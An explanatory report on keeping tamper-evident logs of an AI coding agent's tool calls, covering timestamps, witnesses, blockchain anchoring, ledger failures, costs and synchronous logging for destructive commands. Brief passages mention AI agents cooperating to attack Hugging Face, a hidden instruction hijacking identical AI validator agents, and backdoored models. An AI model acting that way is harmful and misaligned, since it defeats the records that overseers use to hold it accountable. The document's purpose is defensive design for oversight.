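A lawsuit over the deleted database could easily outlast the services that attested to the log. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 signing* explains that Rekor v2 starts a new log every year and freezes the old one. Certificate Transparency logs are also retired, and Valsorda's *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026) describes how Geomys took one offline on schedule in January 2026 and left its archive available for public download. The operator and the client should therefore each keep the inclusion proof, checkpoint, witness signatures and timestamps, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* recommends for software signatures.

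Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Haber and Stornetta named MD4 as a hash function that seemed reasonably secure, but cryptographers had found collisions (two inputs with the same hash) by 1996. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, for which researchers published a collision in 2017.

An intruder can't use a collision attack against an entry that an honest harness has already written, because the attack requires creating both inputs. But a dishonest operator can prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash and stamp one. Haber and Stornetta note that both versions have to make sense, so a strict entry format leaves less room for the random-looking bytes that a collision usually needs.

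A 1991 paper proposed that users renew their timestamps. Before the scheme behind a timestamp is broken, the log's operator gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger scheme, that covers the old one. An auditor then knows that the old timestamp existed before anyone could have forged it, and can still rely on its original date.

If the signature scheme is weakening, the new timestamp can cover just the old tokens, checkpoints and witness signatures, because the hashes still tie those to the log. If the hash function is weakening, the operator has to hash the whole log again with a new function and have the new timestamp cover the result too, which is possible only if the operator still has all 51 megabytes of the log.

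### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Many current logs and witnesses sign with elliptic-curve cryptography. Sigstore originally built one such scheme, ECDSA with the P-256 curve, and SHA-256 into its whole infrastructure, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). IPng's witnesses use another, Ed25519, alongside a newer scheme.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA (an older signature and encryption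 method) or elliptic curves. The New York Times then reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026).

The companies haven't disclosed what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*). Google Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, according to the same newsletter.

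An attacker who could work out private keys from public ones could forge a timestamping authority's token with last year's date, or a checkpoint with a full set of witness signatures. The operator could also disown its genuine signature on entry 70,000 by arguing that somebody else might have made it. But the attacker still couldn't build a different log that matches a root the client had already stored. None of the findings published so far in 2026 breaks SHA-256, so the hash chains and Merkle trees remain sound.

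The replacement for elliptic-curve signatures is post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies intend to switch over themselves by mid-2027. IPng's witnesses already have keys for ML-DSA, one of the standard post-quantum signature schemes. Seven Ed25519 signatures take up 448 bytes, while seven from the smallest version of ML-DSA take up about 17 kilobytes, roughly 31 times the size of the coding agent's inclusion proof.

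Post-quantum schemes can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and Claude found the weakness in about 60 hours of largely independent work. HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme.

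In late November, Anthropic published a new method for attacking ML-DSA with a quantum computer. That attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, so ML-DSA is still a reasonable choice. A cautious operator could ask for both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature on each checkpoint, so that a forger would have to break both. The operator should also use software that can switch algorithms without a redesign, which the US National Security Agency recommends, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

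Operators have to renew a timestamp before anyone can forge it, but nobody can be sure when forgery will become possible. The Times reported that Anthropic had known of the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October, and somebody else may have found it earlier. If an auditor examines an elliptic-curve timestamp dated November 2026 in a few years, they will have to judge whether anyone could have forged it by then. They won't have to make that judgment if several unrelated parties stored the log's root in November, because the root's date then doesn't depend on a signature. An operator whose log has only elliptic-curve timestamps should get a post-quantum one as soon as it finds an authority that offers it.

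## Deciding whether to use a blockchain or other distributed ledger

Witnesses can stop the keeper of a log from showing people different versions, but they still depend on the keeper to publish it. If the coding agent's operator keeps the log and publishes nothing after the client complains, the witnesses have nothing to countersign. A public blockchain has no single keeper. Anyone who pays the fee can submit a record, and many separate computers follow a consensus procedure to agree on which records count and in what order. The client and the operator get one agreed history without first agreeing on a keeper or a set of witnesses.

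If the operator submits two conflicting roots for epoch 700, everybody can see which came first. Some blockchains are also very hard to switch off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other, notes that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, although other chains have had repeated outages.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* anchors its evidence on a blockchain but treats this as one option. Timestamping services, transparency logs and permissioned ledgers (which only approved members can join) may provide similar protection if the designer states whom the auditor has to trust.

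### Whole logs or only their roots

*Blockchain as a Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency* (Akther, Arobee and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording every decision an AI system makes on a blockchain, with its inputs, parameters and outputs. The coding agent's log is small enough for this, but every participant that keeps the full ledger would have to store it. A thousand runs of the same length would add about 51 gigabytes to each copy. Commands to a client's database also tend to contain the client's data, which anyone could read on a public chain. Anchoring only the roots on the chain avoids both problems.

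*BladeChain* (Hafez, Ouda and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course for aircraft engine inspections, keeping photographs of engine blades off the ledger but recording a summary of each one on it. An AI model checks the photographs, which average 2.06 megabytes, for dents, nicks and corrosion. Each ledger entry takes about half a kilobyte and holds the photograph's hash, the defects, the inspector, and the model's name and version. If that version turns out to miss a certain kind of dent, a regulator can list every blade it inspected. The coding agent's operator could likewise publish the model version and the number of destructive commands with each root, so that an auditor would know which parts of the log to examine.

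BladeChain handled 25.8 operations per minute, while an ordinary database on the same laptop-class machine handled 3,617, about 140 times as many. At BladeChain's speed, logging the coding agent's 100,000 calls one by one would take about 65 hours, but the agent makes those calls in 28. The test probably understates what such ledgers can do. Each write took about 2.1 seconds, so 26 writes take most of a minute, which suggests that the test program sent one operation at a time and mostly waited. Hafez and colleagues cite an earlier aircraft-parts ledger, also built on Hyperledger Fabric, that handled over 2,000 transactions per second. If only one root is written per 100 calls, the coding agent needs just one write every 100 seconds.

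### Public and permissioned ledgers

BladeChain is a permissioned ledger with four members: a blade manufacturer, an airline, a repair company and a regulator. Hafez and colleagues rejected public blockchains because their users are pseudonymous, and aviation regulators need to know who signed an inspection. Hafez and colleagues also wanted to avoid fees and delays.

| | Public blockchain | Permissioned ledger |
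|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone who pays the fee | Members with a certificate |
| Who can read | Anyone | Usually the members |
| What discourages cheating | The cost of computing power or deposits | Members' opposing interests, contracts and reputations |
| Who could rewrite the history | Whoever controls enough computing power or deposits | A large enough group of members |

A BladeChain record needs signatures from three of the four members. A gateway program submits the inspection data, and each member's computer automatically runs the same contract on it and signs if the data meets the contract's rules. Three signatures therefore don't mean that three organisations have looked at the blade, and every computer could sign a record that contains a photograph of the wrong blade. If the coding agent's log used such a ledger, three signatures on an approval for call 70,000 would show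 only that the entry had passed the contract's checks.

Those checks can still be useful. BladeChain's contract rejects a flight log entry for a blade that is overdue for inspection. A contract for the coding agent could similarly reject the record of a destructive command that had no earlier approval, a check that an ordinary witness wouldn't make. To stop the command itself, the harness would have to wait for the ledger to accept each command's record before running it.

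### How many participants can cheat

On Bitcoin, participants called miners spend computing power to add batches of records, called blocks, and everyone follows the valid chain that took the most work. To remove an anchored root, an attacker must secretly build a competing chain until it overtakes the public one. Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 Bitcoin paper calculates the chance of success from q, the attacker's share of mining power, p, the honest share, and z, the number of blocks honest miners have built from the anchor onwards.

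1. An attacker who is n blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (q/p)ⁿ, if q is less than p.
2. While honest miners find z blocks, the attacker finds about λ = zq/p on average. The actual number, k, varies by luck and follows a Poisson distribution.
3. Combining the two gives the probability of catching up: 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), where the sum runs from k = 0 to z.

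| Attacker's share of mining power | Chance against 6 blocks | Chance against 18 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% | Less than 0.000001% |
| 23.4% | 3.4% | 0.009% |
| 30% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

Bitcoin users commonly wait for six blocks, which takes about an hour. This protects well against an attacker with 10% of the network's mining power, but much less against one with 30%.

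Permissioned ledgers usually count members instead of computing power. Suppose a ledger has n members, of whom f may lie or go silent. It can't wait for more than n − f answers, because the other f members may never answer. As with witnesses, any two groups that could approve conflicting histories must have an honest member in common. Two groups of n − f share at least n − 2f members, so n − 2f must be greater than f. The smallest such ledger has n = 3f + 1 members, so four organisations can tolerate one member that lies or goes silent, and seven can tolerate two.

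BladeChain has four members and requires three signatures, so it seems to fit the rule. However, three other computers put the signed records in order using a procedure called Raft, which assumes that computers may crash but otherwise follow the procedure. The ledger keeps working if one of the three crashes. Someone who controlled an ordering computer couldn't forge members' signatures, but could hold records back and might be able to send different blocks to different members.

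Hafez and colleagues assume that most of the signing organisations are honest and explicitly exclude collusion among a majority. But the manufacturer, the airline and the repair company can supply the three signatures needed without the regulator, and all three might want to hide a missed crack. A ledger shared by the coding agent's operator, its model provider, its cloud host and the client would have the same problem, because the first three could outvote the client. Requiring the client's signature on every record would fix this, but the client could then block any record it disliked.

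### Ledgers that changed their history

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network, directed its miners to Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, and advertised a "51% takeover". *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) found that Qubic's share of blocks averaged 23.38%. The share came close to or briefly passed 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day. Even so, on September 14 Qubic released a hidden chain longer than the public one, and Monero's computers automatically switched to it. This reorganisation replaced 18 blocks and invalidated about 118 transactions, according to the crypto news site ForkLog.

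At Qubic's average share, the formula gives odds of about 1 in 12,000 for any particular 18 blocks, but the campaign lasted for weeks and Qubic's share was sometimes much higher. Lee and Kim also calculate that Qubic earned 4% less than it would have from honest mining across the periods they analysed. The prospect of losing money can't be relied on to deter an attacker who wants publicity, or an operator who wants to win a lawsuit.

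An anchor in a replaced block isn't necessarily lost, because miners can often add the same transaction again later. But before they do, the operator can sign a second transaction that spends the same coins and carries a different root, and only one of the two can end up on the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the rule that the earliest root for an epoch counts, and a reorganisation could erase the evidence of which was earliest. The client can guard against this by saving the first transaction, which still carries the operator's signature.

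A software flaw caused another reorganisation, on the Litecoin cryptocurrency, in April 2026. Miners with updated software rejected an invalid block but then had trouble producing new ones, while miners with older software built on the invalid block. The valid chain eventually overtook the invalid one, and 13 blocks were discarded. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) reports that attackers used the split, which lasted over three hours, to try to spend the same coins twice. According to an account on index.vn, Litecoin's developers object to calling this a rollback because the discarded chain was never valid. The distinction matters little to an auditor, because a legitimate anchor could have been in one of the discarded blocks.

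On August 30, 2026, the validators of the Cronos blockchain, which do the job that miners do on Bitcoin, rewrote its history to undo an attack. The attacker had manipulated the price of a token and borrowed $120.4 million against it. The validators halted the chain and agreed to restore it to the last block before the attack (The Block, *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback*, 2026). The rollback erased 10,961 blocks, or an hour and 54 minutes of transactions, including those unrelated to the attack, according to Daodu's *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (2026).

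An operator that anchored a root there every 100 seconds would have lost about 68 anchors, covering 6,800 of the coding agent's calls. The first lost anchor would have had nearly 11,000 blocks on top of it. The number of blocks on top of an anchor is weak evidence that the anchor is safe on a chain where a few companies can agree to restart from an earlier block. White explains in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Cronos was relatively easy to halt because it has few validators and the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them.

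Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are much harder to rewind because thousands of independent miners or validators would have to coordinate. This is a fair argument, but it depends on how people behave, not on mathematics. In 2016 most of Ethereum's participants agreed to reverse a large theft. They changed the balances but left the old blocks in place, so a root anchored in those blocks would have survived.

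### Failures around the ledger

An anchored root can also become useless while the chain works normally. In September 2026, somebody spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that had been in maintenance mode since June. That bought enough votes to take over two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) had warned that bad actors or bots could gain control of an organisation this way.

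If an owner or a voting process can change the code of a contract that stores roots, whoever gains control of that power could make the contract return a different root for epoch 700. The original transaction would still be in the chain's history, so an auditor should read the root from there instead of relying on what the contract currently returns. Making the code unchangeable prevents this attack, but it also means that the operator would have to move to a new contract to fix a flaw. The operator and auditor might later disagree about which contract is authoritative, so the signed document that gives the contract's address should also specify how the operator must announce a replacement.

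Someone who stole the operator's anchoring key could publish a false root for epoch 701 before the operator publishes the real one. If the earliest root counts, the real root would then look like misconduct. Requiring signatures from two keys on separate machines makes this harder. In BladeChain's prototype, one gateway holds login credentials for all four organisations and can choose between them using a field in the request, so anyone who took over the gateway could submit records in any member's name. A real deployment would need to keep those credentials apart.

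Many of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum use a single computer, called a sequencer, to order transactions. The sequencer may confirm a transaction within seconds but post the data to Ethereum only later. Until then, the auditor has only the sequencer's confirmation to rely on. These networks can also close. White's *Blur shuts down its Blast blockchain* reports that one of them, Blast, is shutting down less than three years after launch because its costs exceed its revenue, which fell to under $2,000 in a month. An operator that uses such a network should save proof that each anchor also reached Ethereum.

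The files a ledger refers to may be lost even if the ledger survives. BladeChain keeps its photographs in IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their hash, but a file stays available only while some computer on the network stores it. The prototype ran a single IPFS computer, so one failure could leave the four members with only the hashes. Allen and colleagues observe that existing AI platforms with blockchains also appear to store much of their training data elsewhere, often where users can't access it directly. Each member of a shared ledger should keep its own copy of the files, or at least of those it might need in a dispute.

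### Automated attacks and identical validators

The attack on OpenAI's package server is good evidence that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. Researchers have also built many AI tools that look for flaws in contracts. Allen and colleagues found that the classic tools, which use simple machine learning, work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. We can only guess whether AI agents will find a flaw in the software that runs a major blockchain. The flaw in Litecoin shows how much damage one could do, but nothing suggests that an AI found it.

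When anchoring, flaws in the contract and flaws in the blockchain software call for different precautions. A contract that only stores roots can be very short, so programmers can examine every line and perhaps prove it correct. AI tools can help with this before the operator publishes the contract. The software that runs the blockchain is far larger, and a flaw there could affect every contract at once. Using a network whose participants run several independently written versions of this software, or anchoring the same root on two unrelated networks, reduces this risk.

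The elliptic-curve weakness that AI researchers found in 2026 could also affect Bitcoin and Ethereum, which both use elliptic-curve signatures. Somebody who could forge these signatures might anchor roots in an operator's name. Rewriting old Bitcoin blocks would still take enormous computing power, but Ethereum's history depends more heavily on validators' signatures, so forgery might do more harm there. This is speculative too, since the laboratories haven't said which curves their findings affect.

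The n = 3f + 1 rule is useful only if members fail independently. Suppose each of four members has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that two or more are compromised in the same year is about 0.06%. But suppose each member's records are checked before signing by an AI agent, and all four agents run copies of one model. A hidden instruction that works on one copy may work on all of them, and the chance of losing control of the ledger could be close to 1%, about 17 times as high.

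Nobody has documented such a failure on a ledger. The closest evidence is the cooperation among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A mixed group of models would probably be safer, although different models may share weaknesses. The members could also use AI agents only to raise objections and leave the final signature to simpler software or a person.

### Shared records for AI oversight

Clifton and colleagues propose that AI developers use a blockchain as a public record of accidents and mistakes, much as aviation shares safety data, and specify that the network has to be strong enough to protect the record. A company that reported an incident couldn't later delete the report, and other developers could learn from the report. But a company could still report nothing, and a false accusation would remain on the chain permanently. Such a record would need a way to add corrections and some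 independent source of incident reports.

*Blockchain-Enabled Artificial Intelligence and AI Agents for Secure Data Sharing* (Verma, 2026) suggests recording every security alert, a hash of the evidence and the response, so that outsiders can check what a company did. The proposal is sensible, but it draws on four earlier studies that weren't designed to examine blockchains, and Verma doesn't test the combination. Akther and colleagues go further, claiming that recording an AI system's decisions can make its decision-making more interpretable.

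Allen and colleagues reject the idea that this kind of record makes AI trustworthy. A blockchain record that model X received input Y and produced output Z doesn't show that model X really ran. Proving that takes special hardware or computationally intensive cryptography. Even with such a proof, the model might be unreliable or contain a hidden backdoor. Listing the model's training data on a blockchain doesn't prove that the list is correct, and even an accurate list wouldn't be enough to predict how the model behaves. The survey team includes employees of several blockchain companies, which makes their scepticism about this use somewhat more credible.

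The objection refutes the broad claim that a ledger makes AI understandable or trustworthy, but it is much weaker against anchoring. The client in the database dispute wants to know whether the operator altered entry 70,000 after the complaint. An intact anchor from before the complaint can help answer that, even though it provides no information about the model. Allen and colleagues themselves accept some uses of this kind, such as publishing the hashes of open-weight models so that users can check that they have the original.

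Rival states may have a stronger reason to share a ledger, since neither would let the other keep the only record. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records of its training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests having data centres routinely produce verifiable records of the computing power and data used in each training run, along with the evaluations and their results. Data centres could share these records with everyone or only with particular states, and anyone who had them could check that each publicly available model matched a reported run.

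A ledger could fix the date and order of these reports, but it couldn't reveal a training run that a state kept secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of a substantial risk that some parties would break an agreement. Its three goals are to locate AI computing hardware and to verify that known hardware isn't running a large training job and that model evaluations are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20 verification mechanisms and discusses methods such as analog sensors on AI chips. Those measures address the harder problem of detecting unreported activity.

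A permissioned ledger is also a poor fit for two rival states. Under the n = 3f + 1 rule, a ledger with only two members cannot tolerate even one dishonest member, and each state would suspect the other. They could instead send each other signed roots and keep the copies, much as Schneier and Kelsey's logging machines exchange hashes. A shared ledger makes more sense for a larger group, such as ten states or AI companies that want everyone to see the same list but don't trust any one member to keep it.

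### When a ledger is worth having

A distributed ledger is worth using when several parties need the same history, they can't agree on who should keep or witness it, and those with a reason to rewrite it don't control enough of the ledger to do so. If any of these conditions fails, a simpler tool usually gives the same protection.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One operator and one client | Send checkpoints to the client and to a few witnesses |
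| One operator whose log many strangers need to check | A transparency log with witnesses |
| Two rivals that each keep a log | Exchange signed roots |
| Several known organisations that must approve one another's records | A permissioned ledger that can tolerate dishonest members, including those that order the records |
| Parties that can't agree on any keeper or witnesses | Roots on a large public blockchain |

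The coding agent's operator and its client fall into the first row, since the client can keep the checkpoints itself. Also anchoring the roots on Bitcoin or Ethereum would be a reasonable backup in case the client loses its copies or a court suspects it of inventing them. If the operator proposes a permissioned ledger instead, the client should first find out who owns the computers that run it.

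## Setting how often to anchor and how much to verify

After choosing where to anchor the coding agent's log, its operator has to decide how often to anchor it and which actions should wait until their records are safe. Anchoring more often leaves an intruder fewer entries to rewrite, but each anchor on a public blockchain costs a fee. An auditor then has to decide how many of the 100,000 entries to check.

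### What each layer costs and catches

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder one layer at a time. They began with a plain text log and added, in order, the eight-field entries, a hash chain, a Merkle tree over every 100 entries, and anchoring. A program generated up to 10,000 artificial tool calls in eight categories, including shell commands, database queries and approvals. The team ran the timing tests 30 times on one Apple computer, with these results for 10,000 calls (a microsecond, or µs, is a millionth of a second):

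| Layers | Median time per entry | 99% of entries took less than | Size per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20 µs | 31 µs | 272 bytes |
| Eight-field entries | 6 µs | 10 µs | 476 bytes |
| Hash chain added | 48 µs | 77 µs | 477 bytes |
| Merkle tree added | 49 µs | 4,068 µs | 512 bytes |
| Anchoring added | 48 µs | 30,021 µs | 512 bytes |

The 48 microseconds and 512 bytes that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe as added per entry are totals. The plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The eight-field entries took less time than the plain log because the recorder writes them in a compact binary format.

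The median also does not reflect the slowest step. Every hundredth entry closes an epoch, and the recorder then builds the tree and signs the anchoring transaction, which takes about 30 milliseconds. This raises the average to about 350 microseconds per entry, seven times the median. The coding agent would still lose only about 35 seconds in 28 hours, and a real deployment could sign in the background. Logging inside the kernel is harder because it has to keep up with far more events.

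The team also replayed five real SWE-agent runs containing 38 events in total, and the full system took about 14 microseconds longer than the plain log. All 38 were shell commands, file edits or file reads. None was an approval, the kind of entry that matters most in the dispute over call 70,000.

To test detection, the team tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

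| Attack | No hash chain | Hash chain | Merkle tree added | Anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only a change to the last entry, since no later entry held its hash. The Merkle tree detected this change because the recorder had saved every entry's hash when it sealed the epoch.

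These attacks were fairly crude, because the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed all the hashes and roots would pass every check except a comparison with a root held elsewhere. In the test that root was on a blockchain, but a root emailed to the client beforehand would have exposed the fork just as well.

### Five ways to commit to a log

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare anchoring on a blockchain with four alternatives:

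| Method | What the auditor relies on | What the parties must agree on first | Rated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable | Zero |
| Signed summary | The signing key | Whose key to accept | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's keeper | Which log to use | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | The chain staying available | Nothing | Medium |

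The costs in the last column are only ratings, because the team built and measured only the blockchain option. An operator therefore can't tell from the study whether a blockchain is worth its higher cost.

The comparison also makes the blockchain look slightly better than it is because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, the parties still have to agree on which contract and operator identity count, and on who will keep the entries themselves. The transparency log does worse in the table than it should because the comparison leaves out witnesses, who greatly reduce the need to trust the log's keeper.

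Their advice is more modest than the table. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a transparency log or a timestamping authority may work better for two parties who have agreed on an auditor.

### What anchoring costs

For an operator that does choose a blockchain, the cost follows from a short formula:

cost = (events ÷ epoch size) × gas per anchor × gas price × coin price

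Gas is the unit in which Ethereum and similar networks measure the work a transaction requires. Its price is usually given in gwei, or billionths of an ether. With epochs of 100 entries, the coding agent's bill on Ethereum works out like this:

1. 100,000 events ÷ 100 = 1,000 anchors.
2. 1,000 anchors × 91,800 gas = 91.8 million gas.
3. At 30 gwei per unit of gas, that costs 2.754 ether.
4. At $2,500 per ether, that is $6,885.

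Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that the bill falls to $2.30 on a second-layer network, one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, where they assume a gas price of 0.01 gwei. They measured the gas used in 100 transactions on a test network, but they assumed the prices and call them illustrative.

The assumed 30 gwei is far above recent gas prices. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide on Ethereum's own website, gives daily averages near 0.5 gwei for April and warns developers against planning for 10 to 30. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median of 0.062 gwei for November 26. EconoTimes' *Ether's $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026) reports that ether traded at about $1,400 on December 6. At 0.062 gwei and $1,400 per ether, the 1,000 anchors would cost about $8.

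An operator shouldn't budget for only $8, though. On December 3, a week after CoinLab's measurement, the price ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026) showed a gas price of 6.7 gwei, with ether at $1,559. At those prices, the same anchors would cost about $960. CoinLab took a median over 40 blocks and the ticker gives a single live reading, but that hardly explains a hundredfold difference.

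The price of ether matters less. It fell from well above $3,000 earlier in 2026 to a close of $1,328 on December 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026). That fall cuts the anchoring bill by only a little more than half.

Gas prices can also jump within minutes. According to Datawallet's *Ethereum Gas Price Tracker*, the network sets a minimum price, called the base fee, that can rise by up to 12.5% with each block, so it can double in about 72 seconds. At that rate, a hundredfold rise takes about 40 blocks, or eight minutes.

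The operator can set a maximum price for each anchor, but if the base fee goes above it, the anchor has to wait and the compromise window grows. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a system that automatically lengthens epochs when fees spike. A dishonest operator could falsely blame a late anchor on high fees, but an auditor can check this because every Ethereum block records its base fee.

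Second-layer networks now offer smaller savings over Ethereum. At 0.01 gwei and $1,400 per ether, the 1,000 anchors would cost $1.29 on a second layer, about a sixth of the $8 they would cost on Ethereum itself. At the study's prices, the second layer was 3,000 times cheaper. The formula also omits the cost of storing these networks' data on Ethereum, which they pass on to users. Maldonado (2026) reported in *Ethereum se tensa, los blobs suben 400% y los rollups pagan* that the price of that storage jumped by 400% on October 4. When fees are low, the operator might as well anchor directly on Ethereum and avoid relying on a sequencer.

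A planned Ethereum upgrade, Glamsterdam, would increase the gas each anchor needs. Contracts use gas for each new 32-byte storage slot they fill, and *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) proposes raising the amount per slot from 20,000 to 97,920. The anchoring contract's gas use suggests that it fills three new slots per anchor, so each anchor would need about 326,000 gas, three and a half times as much as now.

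The dollar cost might rise by less than the gas charges, because more network capacity tends to lower the gas price. Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes the higher charges as a precondition for roughly tripling that capacity. As of late November, developers planned to activate the upgrade on a test network on December 15 but had set no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

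The operator can avoid the storage charge by putting the 32-byte root in the data field of an ordinary transaction, which currently takes about 22,000 gas, a quarter of what the contract uses. The auditor then has the small inconvenience of searching the operator's past transactions for the root instead of reading it from a contract.

### Choosing the compromise window

The compromise window is the epoch size multiplied by the average time between events. At the coding agent's one call per second, the options look like this for the whole run:

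| Epoch size | Window | Ethereum, study's prices | Second layer, study's prices | Ethereum, quiet (0.062 gwei, $1,400) | Ethereum, busy (6.7 gwei, $1,559) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 | $80 | $9,590 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 | $16 | $1,920 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 | $8 | $960 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | $1,377 | $0.46 | $1.60 | $190 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 | $0.80 | $96 |

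Halving the window doubles the cost throughout the table, so no window length stands out as best. In quiet conditions, the cost is low enough that the operator could choose the shortest window. In busy conditions, the operator has to decide whether the extra protection is worth the cost. An intruder who arrives at a random moment finds about half an epoch unanchored, an average of 50 entries with 100-entry epochs and 500 with 1,000-entry epochs.

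Most of those entries will be harmless, so it is better to close an epoch early when something important happens. If the harness anchored immediately after call 70,000, the extra anchor would cost between one cent and one dollar at the recent prices.

Counting entries also works badly for an agent that works in bursts. If the agent makes 40 calls and then waits six hours for instructions, epochs of 100 entries leave those 40 exposed the whole time. If it later makes 100 calls a second, the operator pays for an anchor every second. A timer avoids both problems. The harness can close an epoch every 100 seconds if it contains any entries, so the cost depends on how long the agent runs rather than how many calls it makes.

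An operator with 1,000 agents can cut the cost further by combining their roots in another Merkle tree and anchoring only that tree's root. The agents then share a single fee, and each inclusion proof needs ten more hashes.

### How long an anchor takes to become final

An anchor takes time to protect the log fully after the harness sends it. Etherscan's *Ethereum Gas Tracker* estimated in 2026 that a transaction takes about 30 seconds to enter a block. Until then, an intruder who has stolen the operator's key can replace the anchor by offering a higher fee for a different transaction. After that, a reorganisation could still remove the anchor until its block reaches finality. On Ethereum, finality means that reversing the block would cost dishonest validators at least a third of all deposits on the network.

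| Where the root goes | First confirmation | When the auditor can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | About 10 minutes | After about an hour, by custom |
| Ethereum | 12 to 30 seconds | After about 13 to 19 minutes |
| Second-layer network | Seconds, on the sequencer's word | When Ethereum has finalised the network's data, which takes longer than Ethereum alone |
| BladeChain's permissioned ledger | About 2 seconds | At once, if enough members and the ordering computers are honest |
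| Witnesses | Less than a second | At once, if enough witnesses are honest |

With epochs of 100 entries on Ethereum, the first entry in an epoch waits 100 seconds for its anchor and then up to 19 minutes for finality. Shrinking the epoch to 10 entries saves only 90 seconds and makes anchoring cost ten times as much. Finality mainly protects against intruders who can reorganise the chain, and very few can. If the client saves a copy of each root as it goes out, it has evidence within seconds against anyone who can't reorganise the chain.

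### When an action should wait for its record

Logging is synchronous when an action can't start until its record is safe, and delayed when the record can be secured afterwards. If each of the coding agent's calls waited 13 minutes for finality on Ethereum, the 28-hour run would take about two and a half years. If each call waited only the 30 seconds needed for its record to enter a block, the run would still take five weeks.

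Delayed logging is fine for most calls. If a crash erases the record of a file listing, the agent can list the files again. Synchronous logging makes sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, sending a payment or emailing a customer. It also makes sense for actions that could give the agent control of the log, such as changing its own permissions, because the record of that action may be the last trustworthy one.

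The harness has to save the command, the policy check and any approval before the action, but it can save the result only afterwards. An auditor who finds a command without a result knows that something went wrong at that point.

The safest compromise is for the agent to wait only until an outside party has a copy, and to anchor to the blockchain later. If 20 of the 100,000 calls are destructive, waiting for finality on each one would add at least four hours in total, while waiting for a witness to countersign would add less than 20 seconds. The client's own server could replace the witness and would also hold the full entry.

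The drawback is that an outage at the outside party stops the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system lets actions go ahead without an anchor when the blockchain is unavailable. As with Shaw's decision service, the operator should change that default so that destructive commands wait, since deleting a database a few hours late does little harm.

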